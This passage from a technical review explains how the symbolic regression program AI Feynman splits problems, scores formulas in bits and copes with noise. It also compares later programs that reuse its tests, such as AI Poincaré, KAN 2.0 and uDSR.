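A network can therefore fit the data well and still be useless for the additivity test. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, found that standard networks were generally too inaccurate for derivative tests and caused their program to miss real structure and report false structure. They estimate that an error of about 10% in the second derivatives is enough to make a test for a zero mixed derivative unreliable. They designed a new kind of network for this reason.

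Deng and colleagues measured how noise affects the tests when no network is used. They added noise to the values of known functions, estimated the derivatives from differences between nearby values, and applied AI Feynman's criteria. The number of expressions they could not split rose from 41 without noise to 81 with noise of up to 10⁻⁶ and 141 with noise of up to 10⁻⁵. This probably overstates the problem for AI Feynman, because dividing a difference by a small step magnifies the noise, whereas a network averages noise over many rows.

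### Adding four velocities

Repeated merging can solve formulas that are far too long for brute-force search. The relativistic sum of four velocities, again as fractions of the speed of light, is

v = [v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + (v₁v₂v₃ + v₁v₂v₄ + v₁v₃v₄ + v₂v₃v₄)] / [1 + (v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₁v₄ + v₂v₃ + v₂v₄ + v₃v₄) + v₁v₂v₃v₄]

Written out like this, the formula takes more than 60 symbols. The gradient over v₁ and v₂ points along (1 − v₂², 1 − v₁²) whatever v₃ and v₄ are, so the two inputs pass the test for generalized symmetry. The program found that they enter only as (v₁ + v₂)/(1 + v₁v₂), which takes eight symbols, and replaced them with a new variable v₁₂. It then merged v₁₂ with v₃ in the same way, and brute-force search found the formula for the two remaining inputs.

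| Step | Inputs left | Values if each velocity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Merge v₁ and v₂ | v₁₂, v₃, v₄ | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Merge v₁₂ and v₃ | v₁₂₃, v₄ | 0.929, 0.5 |
| Brute-force search | None | 0.976 |

Each additional velocity would require one more merge, so in principle the program could find the formula for any number of velocities, but the network would also have to fit a function with more inputs each time.

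### Choosing one split at a time

A table may pass several tests at once, and trying every sequence of splits would take too long. Five options at each of four steps, for example, would give 625 sequences. The program therefore uses a greedy search, which measures the error of every candidate split at each step and tries only the most accurate one. Udrescu and colleagues report that the running time then grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

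To compare different kinds of split, the program starts at a data point, moves to another point with the same value of h, and records how much the network's output changes. If the split is correct, f stays the same when h does. For example, suppose f = x² + y² and the program starts at (2, 4), where f is 20. To test h = x + y, it could move to (3, 3), where h is still 6 but f is 18, which gives an error of 2. To test h = x² + y², it could move to about (3.16, 3.16), where f is still 20. For sums and products of separate parts, the program predicts the value at one corner of a rectangle from the other three, much as in the first version, and records the prediction error.

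The order of the splits often makes no difference. The program can merge four velocities in any order, for example. But a wrong merge loses information that later steps can't recover. Suppose part of a formula is x + y + 0.001xy, and the program replaces x and y with their sum. At (1, 5) and (3, 3), the sum is 6, but the correct values are 6.005 and 6.009. A formula that uses only the sum gives the same value at both points, so the rest of the search can find at best a good approximation. The program keeps any formulas it found before the merge, but it doesn't go back to try the second-best split.

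### Results on modular equations

Udrescu and colleagues tested the second version on 12 new equations with the kinds of structure it looks for. Within two hours per equation, it solved all 12. The first version solved five, and so did Eureqa. Here are some of the equations:

| Equation | Structure |
|---|---|
| xy − √(1 − x²)√(1 − y²) | cos(arccos x + arccos y) |
| y√(1 − x²) + x√(1 − y²) | sin(arcsin x + arcsin y) |
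| (x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4) | The fourth root of a sum |
| [R₂/(R₁ + R₂) − Rₓ/(Rₓ + R₃)]V₁, the voltage across a Wheatstone bridge | V₁ separates, and the resistances matter only through R₁/R₂ and R₃/Rₓ |

A three-input version of the first equation has four terms and six square roots. For this equation, the program returned cos(arccos x + arccos y + arccos z), which is equivalent for inputs between −1 and 1 and much easier to understand.

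Udrescu and colleagues chose all 12 equations before testing any, so they did not select the ones that worked, but they chose equations with modular structure. The set also contains fewer than 12 independent problems, because six are addition formulas for velocities or angles and two describe the same electric circuit. The perfect score is good evidence that the program can find such structure in noiseless data, but it doesn't show how often real problems have it. An anonymous reviewer of their paper similarly objected that published formulas are usually already in the right coordinates, which makes them easier than the problems a scientist would meet in practice.

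The gradient tests probably contributed little to the four made-up formulas that the second version solved and the first did not. One of the four has a single input:

β = 213.80940889 (1 − e^(−0.54723748542α))

The difficulty here is in the constants, and there is nothing to merge or separate. For all four equations, the program first approximated the constants as fractions and then refined them by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error. Udrescu and colleagues list only one of the four as having a property that the new tests check for, which is compositionality.

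### What the program cannot split

The gradient tests do not help with a long formula in one variable. With one input, the gradient is a single number, and scaling it to length 1 leaves only +1 or −1. Every candidate h then matches, so the direction contains no information. This is why the program could not recover the long α part of the made-up formula with α³e^(−α).

A theorem by Deng and colleagues suggests that better tests would not fully solve this problem. When a function is split into two parts and every variable in one part also appears in the other, infinitely many pairs of parts fit the data equally well. For example, xy + sin y is the sum of xy and sin y, but also of xy + y² and sin y − y². Similarly, α³e^(−α) is α³ times e^(−α), but also α² times αe^(−α). A program could still choose the simplest pair, but it would have to search for it.

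Terms that share a variable cause a similar difficulty. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂x₃), both terms contain x₂, so the function is not separable, and no pair of inputs passes the test for generalized symmetry. Brute-force search can find this formula because the formula has only eight symbols, but could not find a sum of two long terms that share a variable.

The new tests also can't split Jackson's formula for the force on a charge near a conducting sphere. In its reduced form, a − a/[4πb(1 − a²)²], the ratio of the partial derivatives isn't separable. The repeated failure on the gravitational-wave formula is more surprising, because the second version can change the sign of a negative output and then take its logarithm, which would turn this formula into a sum of separate parts. Udrescu and colleagues do not explain why it still failed.

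Sometimes the program finds the right split but can't solve one of the parts. In the formula

22 − 4.2(cos α − tan β) tanh γ / sin χ

it found that γ and χ separate from the rest. It then failed to identify tanh γ, because its symbol set had no hyperbolic tangent and each brute-force search lasted only a minute. Udrescu and colleagues expect that a longer search or an extra symbol would solve it.

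Small datasets pose a different problem, because the network may learn their noise. Udrescu and colleagues argue that this makes a function look less modular, so the program is more likely to find no formula than a false one. The same reviewer inferred that the program might not work with only tens of rows. In *Fast Neural Models for Symbolic Regression at Scale*, Costa, Dangovski and colleagues (2020) ran AI Feynman on small real-world datasets with no known formula, which they describe as a worst case for the program. They used only datasets with at most ten inputs, because the program examines every subset of the inputs. They also rescaled the data beforehand, which can hide a simple symmetry. For example, if x and y become ax + b and cy + d, a function of xy is no longer a function of the product of the two rescaled columns.

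## Choosing a formula when the data are noisy or few

The first version of AI Feynman accepts a formula only if its error is below a fixed threshold. With noisy data, even the correct formula can have an error above this threshold, and the program then rejects it.

A higher error threshold accepts wrong formulas. Suppose a table gives the kinetic energy of bodies moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light. In this range, Newton's mv²/2 is at most 0.75% below Einstein's formula, mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1). With 1% noise, both formulas have errors of about 1%, so any threshold that accepts one will accept the other.

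For their noise tests, Udrescu and Tegmark adjusted the thresholds to the noise level so that the program would return nothing rather than an approximation. They could do this because they had added the noise themselves, but someone with real measurements may not know the noise level. They suggested returning a Pareto frontier instead of a single formula, as the second version of the program does. The frontier contains every formula for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. The correct formula is more likely to be on this list than to be the single formula a program picks.

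### Measuring complexity in bits

To compare formulas, the second version measures both complexity and error in bits. Udrescu and colleagues use these description lengths:

| Object | Bits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integer m, ignoring its sign | log₂(1 + m) | 2 takes 1.6 bits |
| Fraction m/n | log₂[(1 + m)n] | ½ takes 2 bits |
| Real number r | ½ log₂[1 + (r/ε)²], with ε = 2⁻³⁰ | 0.4998 takes 29 bits |
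| Formula | k log₂ n, plus the bits for its constants | mv²/2 takes 13.6 bits |

The constant ε is a precision of about 10⁻⁹, and differences smaller than this hardly matter. For numbers much larger than ε, the third rule is nearly the same as 30 + log₂ r.

In the last rule, n is the number of different variables and operations in the formula, and k is the total number of times they appear. The kinetic energy formula, written as m × v × v / 2, has four different variables and operations (m, v, × and /), which appear six times in total. They take 6 × log₂ 4 = 12 bits, and the constant 2 adds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

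The result depends on how we write the formula. The equivalent expression ½ × m × v × v again uses six symbols in total, but only three different ones, so it takes 6 × log₂ 3 + 2 ≈ 11.5 bits. Udrescu and colleagues call their measure a crude approximation that is convenient to compute.

### Measuring errors in bits

The program applies the rule for real numbers to the error in each row and averages the results. Large errors count for much less than they do in a squared error:

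| Error in one row | Bits | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20.0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 100 |

From the first row to the last, the squared error grows 10⁸ times, but the number of bits grows by only two-thirds.

Measuring error in bits reduces the influence of outliers. Suppose ten measurements of a constant give 2 nine times and 12 once, because of a mistake. The squared error is smallest for the average, 3, which matches none of the measurements. Encoding the errors takes 303 bits for the value 3 (30 for each of the nine good rows and 33.2 for the bad one), but only 33.3 bits for the value 2, all of them for the bad row.

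Udrescu and colleagues fit the curve ax³/(e^(x/b) − 1), where the correct values are a = b = 1, to data with outliers. Minimizing the squared error gives a ≈ 0.89 and b ≈ 1.056, while minimizing the error in bits gives the correct values.

The measure has a weakness when there are few rows. With noise of 0.01, a typical error counts as about 23 bits. Adjusting a constant can often make a formula pass exactly through one row, which reduces that row's count to zero. This lowers the average by 2.3 bits in a table of ten rows, as much as dividing every error by five would, but makes almost no difference in a table of 100,000 rows.

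### Rejecting and combining candidates

The brute-force search tries formulas in order of complexity and keeps each one that has a lower average error than all those before it. Computing this average over the whole table for every candidate would be slow, so the program puts the rows in random order and tests each candidate on one row at a time. After m rows, it calculates

z = √m · (d − d\*)/σ\*

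Here d is the candidate's average error so far, in bits, while d\* and σ\* are the mean and standard deviation of the errors of the best formula found so far. The program rejects the candidate as soon as z exceeds 10.

Suppose d\* is 20 bits and σ\* is 2. The test rejects a candidate with errors of 28 bits after seven rows, but needs 401 rows to reject one with errors of 21 bits. If an outlier gives the correct formula an error of 33 bits in the first row, z is only 6.5 and the test keeps the formula. The first version would have rejected it immediately. With a σ\* of 1, however, the same outlier would give z = 13, and the new test would reject the formula too. Raising the limit of 10 makes it rarer to reject a correct formula but slows the search.

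When the program splits a problem, each part has its own frontier, and any candidate for one part can be combined with any candidate for another. Four parts with five candidates each give 625 combinations. The program therefore combines two parts at a time and removes every result that is both more complex and less accurate than another. If five formulas remain after each step, it evaluates only 75 combinations. Udrescu and colleagues report that the number of formulas on a frontier typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For example, if complexity and accuracy were unrelated, 1,000 candidates would leave about seven or eight formulas.

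### Rounding fitted constants

After the search, the program replaces the fractions in its formulas with real numbers and adjusts them by gradient descent to fit the data better. It then tries rounding these constants to zero, integers and simple fractions, a step Udrescu and colleagues call snapping. For a formula with three constants, snapping to integers produces three new candidates. The first rounds the constant closest to an integer, the second rounds the two closest, and the third rounds all three.

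A fit to noisy data would rarely give exactly ½ in the formula for kinetic energy. It might give 0.4998, which takes 29 bits as a real number. Rounding it to ½ saves 27 bits and changes the output by only 0.04%, which barely affects the error if the noise is 1%. The program adds the rounded formula to the frontier and removes any formulas that are both more complex and less accurate.

### What the user sees

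The program's output is a list of formulas with the complexity and error of each. Udrescu and colleagues ran it on data for kinetic energy as a function of m, v and c, and got a frontier of four formulas. One was mv²/2 and another was Einstein's formula. Between them was an unfamiliar one:

mc²[1/cos(v/c) − 1]

The table compares the three formulas, with energies as multiples of mc²:

| v/c | Einstein's formula | Formula with cosine | mv²/2 |
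|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00504 | 0.00502 | 0.00500 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.139 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.435 | 0.320 |

The cosine formula has no physical meaning, but it is a better approximation than mv²/2. At low speeds, Einstein's formula is approximately mv²/2 + 3mv⁴/(8c²), and the cosine formula is approximately mv²/2 + 5mv⁴/(24c²). The cosine formula's second term has the right form but is five-ninths of the right size. A physicist would probably prefer the first two terms of Einstein's formula, but Udrescu and colleagues explain that this expression is too complex to be on the frontier.

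To decide which formulas to take seriously, Udrescu and colleagues suggest looking for corners in the frontier, where a small increase in complexity has greatly improved accuracy and further increases help much less. Here the corners are mv²/2 and Einstein's formula. Knowledge of physics also helps. Einstein's formula gives infinite energy at the speed of light, while the cosine formula gives only 0.85mc² there and allows speeds up to 1.57c.

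Noise makes the choice harder by removing the advantage of the more accurate formulas. Suppose mv²/2 is typically off by 0.03, an error that takes about 25 bits per row to record. With noise of 0.001, the error of Einstein's formula takes about 20 bits, so that formula is clearly better. With noise of 0.03, its error also takes about 25 bits, so its extra complexity brings almost no gain. When Udrescu and colleagues added noise in their tests, the error of the most accurate formula likewise rose until that formula was no better than simpler approximations.

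### Learning probability distributions from samples

Sometimes the data are random samples from an unknown probability distribution, such as repeated measurements of a particle's position. The table has no output column, because nobody has measured the probability density. The second version first estimates the density with a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms the samples so that they follow a normal distribution. The transformation must be reversible so that the program can work back to the density of the original samples.

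For example, suppose people's heights in centimetres follow a normal distribution with mean 170 and standard deviation 10. The transformation g(x) = (x − 170)/10 then gives the standard normal distribution, whose density at zero is 0.399. Since g compresses each centimetre to a tenth of a unit, the density at 170 cm is 0.399/10, or about 0.04 per centimetre. In general, the estimate is

f(x) = n[g(x)] · |J|

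where n is the density of the normal distribution and J measures how much g stretches or compresses space near x. With several inputs, J is the determinant of the matrix of g's partial derivatives.

The program then searches for a formula for f. It discards candidates that give negative probabilities or that it can't scale to a total probability of 1. It ranks the rest by how probable they make held-out samples.

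Udrescu and colleagues tested this on ten distributions, and the program solved eight:

| Samples needed | Distributions |
|---|---|
| 100 | Laplace distribution, e^(−\|x\|)/2 |
| 1,000 | Normal distribution of two correlated variables; lowest hydrogen orbital |
| 10,000 | Two beta distributions; a diffraction pattern |
| 100,000 | Harmonic oscillators in one and two dimensions |

Eureqa solved six of the ten distributions, and the first version of AI Feynman solved seven. Neither has its own method for estimating densities, so they presumably used the same flows. If so, the flows account for most of the success, and the second version's search solved only one or two more distributions than the other programs.

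Both failures were hydrogen orbitals whose density contains cos²θ. For the simpler of the two, the program preferred cos(cos θ), which takes three symbols instead of five. After adding and multiplying by suitable constants, the two are nearly the same:

| θ | cos²θ | [1 − cos(cos θ)]/0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

The flow was not accurate enough to distinguish them, so the shorter formula won.

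### How much noise each version tolerates

Udrescu and Tegmark added random noise to the output column and increased it tenfold at a time until the first version of AI Feynman failed. They report that it still solved "almost half" of the 100 Feynman equations at a relative noise level of 1%, and their tables list 39.

Udrescu and colleagues repeated the test with the second version, up to a level of 10⁻¹. They held back 10% of the rows and ranked the formulas on the frontier by their error in bits on those rows. An equation counted as solved only if the top-ranked formula was equivalent to the true one, with any irrational constants correct to 0.01%. The table gives the number of equations by the highest level at which each version solved them:

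| Highest noise level | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 0 | 73 |
| 10⁻² | 39 | 15 |
| 10⁻³ | 35 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 21 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 0 |

The second version tolerated more noise on 92 of the equations. The improvement was tenfold for 47 of them, a hundredfold for 31 and a thousandfold for 14.

However, the two tests may not have used the same noise scale. Udrescu and Tegmark multiplied the noise by the root-mean-square size of the output, so a level of 10⁻¹ means 10% noise. Udrescu and colleagues give a standard deviation of 10⁻¹ and don't mention scaling. For the potential energy mgz, with all three inputs between 1 and 5, the root-mean-square output is about 33, so unscaled noise of 0.1 would be about 0.3%.

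Udrescu and colleagues probably did scale the noise. The second version recovered the standard normal distribution at a noise level of 10⁻¹, but the typical size of this output is only 0.07 for inputs between 1 and 5, so unscaled noise would have been larger than the output. They also list the old and new noise levels side by side as if they were comparable. Still, the size of the improvement remains uncertain unless the code for the experiments confirms the scaling.

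With 100,000 rows, even 10% noise averages out enough for a fit to determine a constant factor to about 0.03%. A fitted value of 0.4999 is then easy to recognize as ½. Both tests also added noise only to the output, whereas in real measurements the inputs are usually noisy too.

### How many rows the program needs

Udrescu and Tegmark tested how much data the first version needs by repeatedly cutting each table to a tenth of its rows until the program failed. Without noise, ten rows were enough for most of the equations.

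A rough count shows why so few rows can be enough. If a formula has to match an output to one part in 100,000, a single row eliminates all but about 1 in 100,000 unrelated formulas. Two rows leave about one in ten billion, enough to single out one of the 5.8 billion valid strings of length ten. With 1% noise, eliminating as many would take about five rows. This count covers only unrelated formulas, and close approximations to the correct one are much harder to eliminate.

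The equations that needed the neural network required far more data, because the network has to learn the function before the program can test it. The table lists all seven, with the highest noise level each version tolerated:

| Equation | Rows needed by the first version | Noise, first version | Noise, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution with variable standard deviation | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
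| Dielectric constant | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Normal distribution with variable mean as well | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Distance in polar coordinates | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Molecule in an oscillating field | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ |
| Electric field of a dipole | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
| Newton's law of gravitation | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |

With noise of 10⁻¹, the second version recovered only one of these seven equations, compared with 72 of the other 93. The 73 it recovered are therefore mostly simple formulas, and the problems that set AI Feynman apart from other programs are also the most sensitive to noise.

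The first version recovered none of the seven at a noise level of 10⁻². One likely reason is that it uses its network only if the validation error is below 10⁻². The validation rows contain the same noise as the rest, so at 1% noise even a perfect network would have an error of about 10⁻².

### Whether noise can create false formulas

Udrescu and colleagues write that overfitting is not among their program's common failures, and give four reasons:

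- The program stops training the network when its error on held-back rows starts to rise.
- It avoids using the network outside the range of the data.
- Noise that the network has learned usually hides structure instead of creating it.
- Choosing the shortest total description provably avoids overfitting.

The third reason is the most important, and it is plausible because a random error is unlikely to satisfy a symmetry at thousands of points. But noise can also make the tests less strict. In the first version of AI Feynman, the error they allow grows with the neural network's validation error. If noise raises the validation error to 0.5%, the separability test will accept a false split that is off by up to 5%.

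The fourth reason applies to exact description lengths, but the program uses approximate ones and doesn't use them to train the network. A reviewer of the paper by Udrescu and colleagues asked whether the training minimized description length, and pointed out that overfitting could still be a significant problem if it didn't. According to the published version, the network minimizes root-mean-square error.

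Udrescu and Tegmark found that some equations needed 100 rows of data because, with only ten, the first version could "discover" an incorrect equation that was too simple. Errors in the flow led the second version to make a similar mistake when it chose cos(cos θ).

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (2022), Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues studied the more general question of when any method at all could identify the true formula from noisy data. They generated data from known formulas and sampled many candidate formulas with a program called the Bayesian machine scientist. If any candidate had a shorter total description than the true formula, they counted the true formula as unlearnable from that table, because the data would give no reason to prefer it.

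With little noise, the true formula always had the shortest description. With a lot of noise, the shortest description belonged to a trivial formula, such as a constant. The change happened abruptly, at approximately this noise level:

s = δ √[N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)]

Here N is the number of rows, δ is the standard deviation of the true formula's output, k is the number of fitted constants in that formula, and Δ is how much longer that formula is than the trivial one, in natural units of 1.44 bits each. For a formula with k = 1 and Δ = 10, the limit is 2.2δ with 100 rows and 22δ with 10,000 rows.

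This is an upper limit, because another formula may beat the true one at a lower noise level. The same reasoning applies to any simpler formula if δ now stands for its typical difference from the true one. If δ is a hundred times smaller, so is the noise limit, which means a close approximation can replace the true formula at a much lower noise level than a constant can.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues saw such false formulas in their experiments. When they tested one formula with tables of 100 rows, wrong candidates began to beat the true one in some tables at a noise level of about 0.6. Trivial formulas, meaning a constant or a single variable, hardly appeared below a level of 2. Almost all the wrong formulas that won between these levels were therefore nontrivial, and no one could have detected the mistake from the data.

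Noise can make AI Feynman return the wrong formula, most likely one that is too simple. Udrescu and colleagues are probably right that the program seldom returns a needlessly complicated formula that fits the noise.

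## Later programs that reuse the tests

AI Feynman requires a table whose columns are already physical quantities, and it handles every step itself, from the structure tests to the final search. Some later programs prepare the variables before AI Feynman runs. Others keep its tests for symmetry and separability but search for the formulas differently.

### Finding the variables in a video

*Symbolic Pregression* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) added a step before regression that turns each frame of a video into a few coordinates. This is needed because a video of a flying rocket records the colours of thousands of pixels, not the rocket's position.

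The program trains three neural networks together. An encoder turns a frame of 64 × 64 color pixels (12,288 numbers) into a point with a few coordinates, and a decoder turns the point back into a frame. A third network predicts each point from the previous two, because one point alone does not determine the rocket's velocity.

Accurate predictions alone don't determine the coordinates. Suppose the rocket moves steadily through positions 1, 2 and 3. Doubling the last position and subtracting the one before it gives the next: 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. If the encoder used u = x³, the values would be 1, 8 and 27, and the same rule would give 15. A more complicated rule could still predict 27 exactly. Udrescu and Tegmark found that the networks learn complicated coordinates by default because there are so many complicated ones. They call this the Alexander principle, after the child of one of the two researchers,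 who complied with requests in the most complicated way he could.

They therefore trained the networks to minimize

L = L_recon + αL_pred + βL_nl + γL_acc

The first two terms measure the errors in the redrawn frames and in the predicted points. The third measures how nonlinear the prediction rule is, and the fourth measures the predicted acceleration. The constants α, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

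The program also had trouble with folds in the encoder's first map of the frames. In two dimensions, the encoder cannot flatten these folds without pushing one part of the map through another, but with more dimensions it has room to unfold them. Udrescu and Tegmark cite a theorem that a d-dimensional surface cannot form a knot in more than 3(1 + d)/2 dimensions. For d = 2 the limit is 4.5, so they trained with five coordinates and then kept the two directions that contained over 90% of the variation.

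They tested the program on simulated videos of a rocket moving in five ways, with about 3,000 to 5,000 frames for each. They estimated velocities and accelerations from the learned coordinates and gave them to AI Feynman, which found these laws (each dot means a rate of change):

| Motion | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| No force | ẍ = 0 | ÿ = 0 |
| Gravity | ẍ = −1 | ÿ = −1 |
| Magnetic field | ẍ = ẏ/3 | ÿ = −ẋ/3 |
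| Harmonic oscillator | ẍ = −4x/9 | ÿ = −y/9 |
| Quartic oscillator | ẍ = −7.3 × 10⁻⁶(x² + y²)x | ÿ = −7.3 × 10⁻⁶(x² + y²)y |

Apart from a small error in the last constant, these are the laws used in the simulations, written in different units. Since the learned coordinates could be shifted, rotated or stretched, Udrescu and Tegmark chose the coordinates that made the five laws shortest in total. For example, a shift turns ẍ = 2.236 − x into ẍ = −x.

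The encoder also recovered ordinary coordinates from 3,000 severely warped frames of the magnetic motion. The penalties apply only to the prediction rule, so the encoder can be as complicated as undoing the warping requires. In another test, it ignored up to ten smaller rockets scattered over each frame. But every video was a simulation of one main object against a fixed background, and the five laws in the table came from undistorted videos.

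### Counting conserved quantities

A conserved quantity, such as the energy of a planet in orbit, stays the same throughout a motion and so restricts where the motion can go. For a mass on a spring with position x and velocity v, the energy in suitable units is (x² + v²)/2, which means the point (x, v) moves around a circle. The plane has two dimensions and the circle has one, so there is one conserved quantity.

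*AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2020) uses this idea to count conserved quantities from recorded motion without using the equations. The program moves a point on the trajectory a short random distance, and a neural network pulls it back towards the trajectory. If the trajectory is a circle, the network undoes movement across the circle but keeps movement along it. After many repetitions, the points have spread out in some directions and hardly at all in others. The number of directions with almost no spread is the number of conserved quantities.

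The count of conserved quantities was correct for all five simulated systems that Liu and Tegmark tried: one for a spring, three for a planet's orbit, one for a double pendulum, one for a particle in a magnetic trap, and six for three bodies under gravity. It was also correct for each of 100 random starting points per system. But the method examines one trajectory at a time, so a special trajectory can raise the count. When both arms of the double pendulum start at about 65°, they repeat the same motion forever, and the program counts three instead of one.

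Liu and Tegmark used AI Feynman to find formulas for the conserved quantities. The data have no output column, and any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved, so they set the output to 1 for every row of one trajectory and 2 for every row of another. If the two trajectories are of a spring with energies ½ and 2, for example, AI Feynman should find (x² + v²)/3 + 2/3, which is the energy in different units plus a constant.

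AI Feynman found 10 of the 13 formulas. Four of these were simple averages of the three bodies' positions or velocities, which the program had already identified with linear algebra. It missed three, including the energy of a double pendulum with large swings, which Schmidt and Lipson's program had found in 2009. Liu and Tegmark counted a formula as correct if its coefficients were within 3%, whereas the noise tests of AI Feynman's second version required irrational constants to be within 0.01%.

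*AI Poincaré 2.0* (Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark, 2022) starts from the differential equations instead of recorded motion. If the state z changes at the rate f(z), a quantity H is conserved exactly when ∇H · f = 0. For the spring, f = (v, −x) and ∇H = (x, v), so ∇H · f = xv − vx = 0. One part of the program represents H as a neural network, and another searches for formulas and quickly rejects those that fail. The program also checks that the quantities it finds are independent, so it does not count H and H² separately.

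### Symmetries hidden by the coordinates

AI Feynman's tests can miss a symmetry if the data use the wrong coordinates. Liu and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-learning hidden symmetries*, give the example of an oscillator with these equations:

da/dt = (1 + a) ln(1 + b) and db/dt = −(1 + b) ln(1 + a)

The equations da/dt = (1 + a) ln(1 + b) and db/dt = −(1 + b) ln(1 + a) become dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x if a = e^(x/2) − 1 and b = e^(p/2) − 1. The new equations stay the same when the point (x, p) rotates around the origin.

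Their program uses a neural network to look for a change of coordinates that makes the equations satisfy the condition for a chosen symmetry. It rewrites the equations in the new coordinates, measures how badly they violate the condition, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. It counts a violation below 10⁻³ as a tentative discovery. AI Feynman then looks for a formula for the change of coordinates, and if the formula is exact, the violation drops to zero.

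Liu and Tegmark tested the program on six systems, and it found every symmetry they were looking for. The most impressive example is a black hole. Karl Schwarzschild's equations for the space and time around it appear to break down at its edge. It took physicists 17 years to find coordinates that remove this problem and make space look the same everywhere at a given time. The program found the change of coordinates, and AI Feynman identified its formula:

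t′ = t + 2M[2u + ln((u − 1)/(u + 1))], where u = √(r/2M)

Here M is the mass of the black hole and r is the distance from its centre. Liu and Tegmark gave the program substantial help by specifying which symmetry to look for and using the known rotational symmetry to reduce the four coordinates to two. They had also disguised the equations in three of the six systems.

The program starts from known equations that it can evaluate exactly at any point, so it avoids AI Feynman's main difficulty with surrogate networks. Its network represents only the change of coordinates. The program is useful for simplifying a known theory, but someone with only a table of measurements would first have to estimate the equations.

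### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An ordinary neural network applies the same fixed function in every neuron and learns the weights between them. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) instead learns a separate curve for each connection and adds up the results. A small KAN is therefore easier to read as a formula. For example, it can represent xy as [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4, using only sums and functions of one variable. *KAN 2.0* (2024) adds multiplication, so the network can represent xy directly.

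It also introduces a tool that converts a trained network into a tree of its parts, using tests based largely on AI Feynman's second version. The tool can analyse either kind of network. It first looks for generalized symmetries in pairs of inputs, then in larger groups, and checks whether each group is also separable. For instance, take

(x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²

The tree first joins x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, and then joins the two pairs.

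Like the second version's additivity test, the test for sums checks whether mixed derivatives are zero, but it applies this check to f directly. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the mixed derivative is 1 for the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) and zero for the other four pairs, so the function splits into one part that depends on x₁ and x₂ and another that depends on x₃ and x₄. For products, the tool applies the same test to ln |f|. When there are many inputs, checking only pairs is much faster than testing every possible way to divide them.

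The faster test is also more sensitive to errors in the network. If the error is a ripple, 10⁻⁴ sin(20x₁) sin(20x₂), it can change the result of AI Feynman's original sum test by at most 0.0004, because that test combines four values of the network. The KAN tool's test uses the mixed derivative, which the same ripple can change by as much as 0.04, a hundred times more. The KAN tool's symmetry test also needs an extra derivative, because it calculates how quickly the gradient's direction changes, while AI Feynman compares the direction at different points.

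*KAN 2.0* acknowledges that the results can depend on the threshold and on the random numbers used to start training. One of its examples shows how an inaccurate network can mislead the tests. The function was

sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²)

Early in training, both a KAN and an ordinary network appeared to be products of three separate parts, one for each input. The tool correctly kept x₂ and x₃ together only after the networks had trained longer. A network that has not finished learning can be simpler than the target function, and so pass tests that the function would fail. Udrescu and colleagues argue that noise in a network usually hides structure instead of creating it, which may be true of a network that has learned noise but is not always true of one that is still learning.

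Once the tool has found the structure, the user can train a second KAN with that structure built in and match each of its curves to a known function. This worked for the formula qvB/m, where all four inputs separate. But matching can be difficult even for short formulas. In another example, a KAN learned the laws of motion of a relativistic particle, whose kinetic energy contains 1/√(1 − v²). The matching failed at first because it considered only simple functions. After the researchers specified that the first step was a square, the correct function, x^(−1/2), appeared among the top five candidates, but x^(1/2) fitted slightly better. To choose between the two, they needed to know that the energy becomes infinite at the speed of light.

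*KAN 2.0* also reports converting all 120 equations in the Feynman database into networks. This is the reverse of recovering a formula from data, so the result does not show how many of the equations a KAN could recover.

### Combining the tests with other searches

AI Feynman may split a problem correctly and still fail because one part is too long for brute-force search. In *A Unified Framework for Deep Symbolic Regression* (2022), Landajuela, Lee and colleagues kept its method of splitting problems but replaced the search. They argue that AI Feynman is best understood as a way to simplify problems, which can be combined with any search method.

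Their program, uDSR, uses AI Feynman's tests to divide a table into smaller ones. It then searches for each formula with a combination of four methods:

- A neural network writes formulas one symbol at a time. Training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to the best formulas.
- Genetic programming improves each batch of formulas, and the best results become training examples for the network.
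- Before seeing the user's data, the network practises on a large set of artificial problems, which helps it make better first guesses.
- A special symbol, `LINEAR`, stands for a whole polynomial. The program calculates its coefficients directly instead of searching for them.

The last method extends AI Feynman's trick of transforming the output before fitting a polynomial. Landajuela and colleagues give this example:

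y = sin(x₁) + e^(1.2x₁³ + 3.4x₁x₂)

The network only has to propose sin(x₁) + e^`LINEAR`. The program then calculates ln(y − sin x₁) for each row and fits a polynomial to the results. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, for example, y is 19.02 and the logarithm is 2.9, which equals 1.2 + 1.7. AI Feynman could not solve this formula by taking the logarithm of the whole output, because the sine term would still be inside the logarithm.

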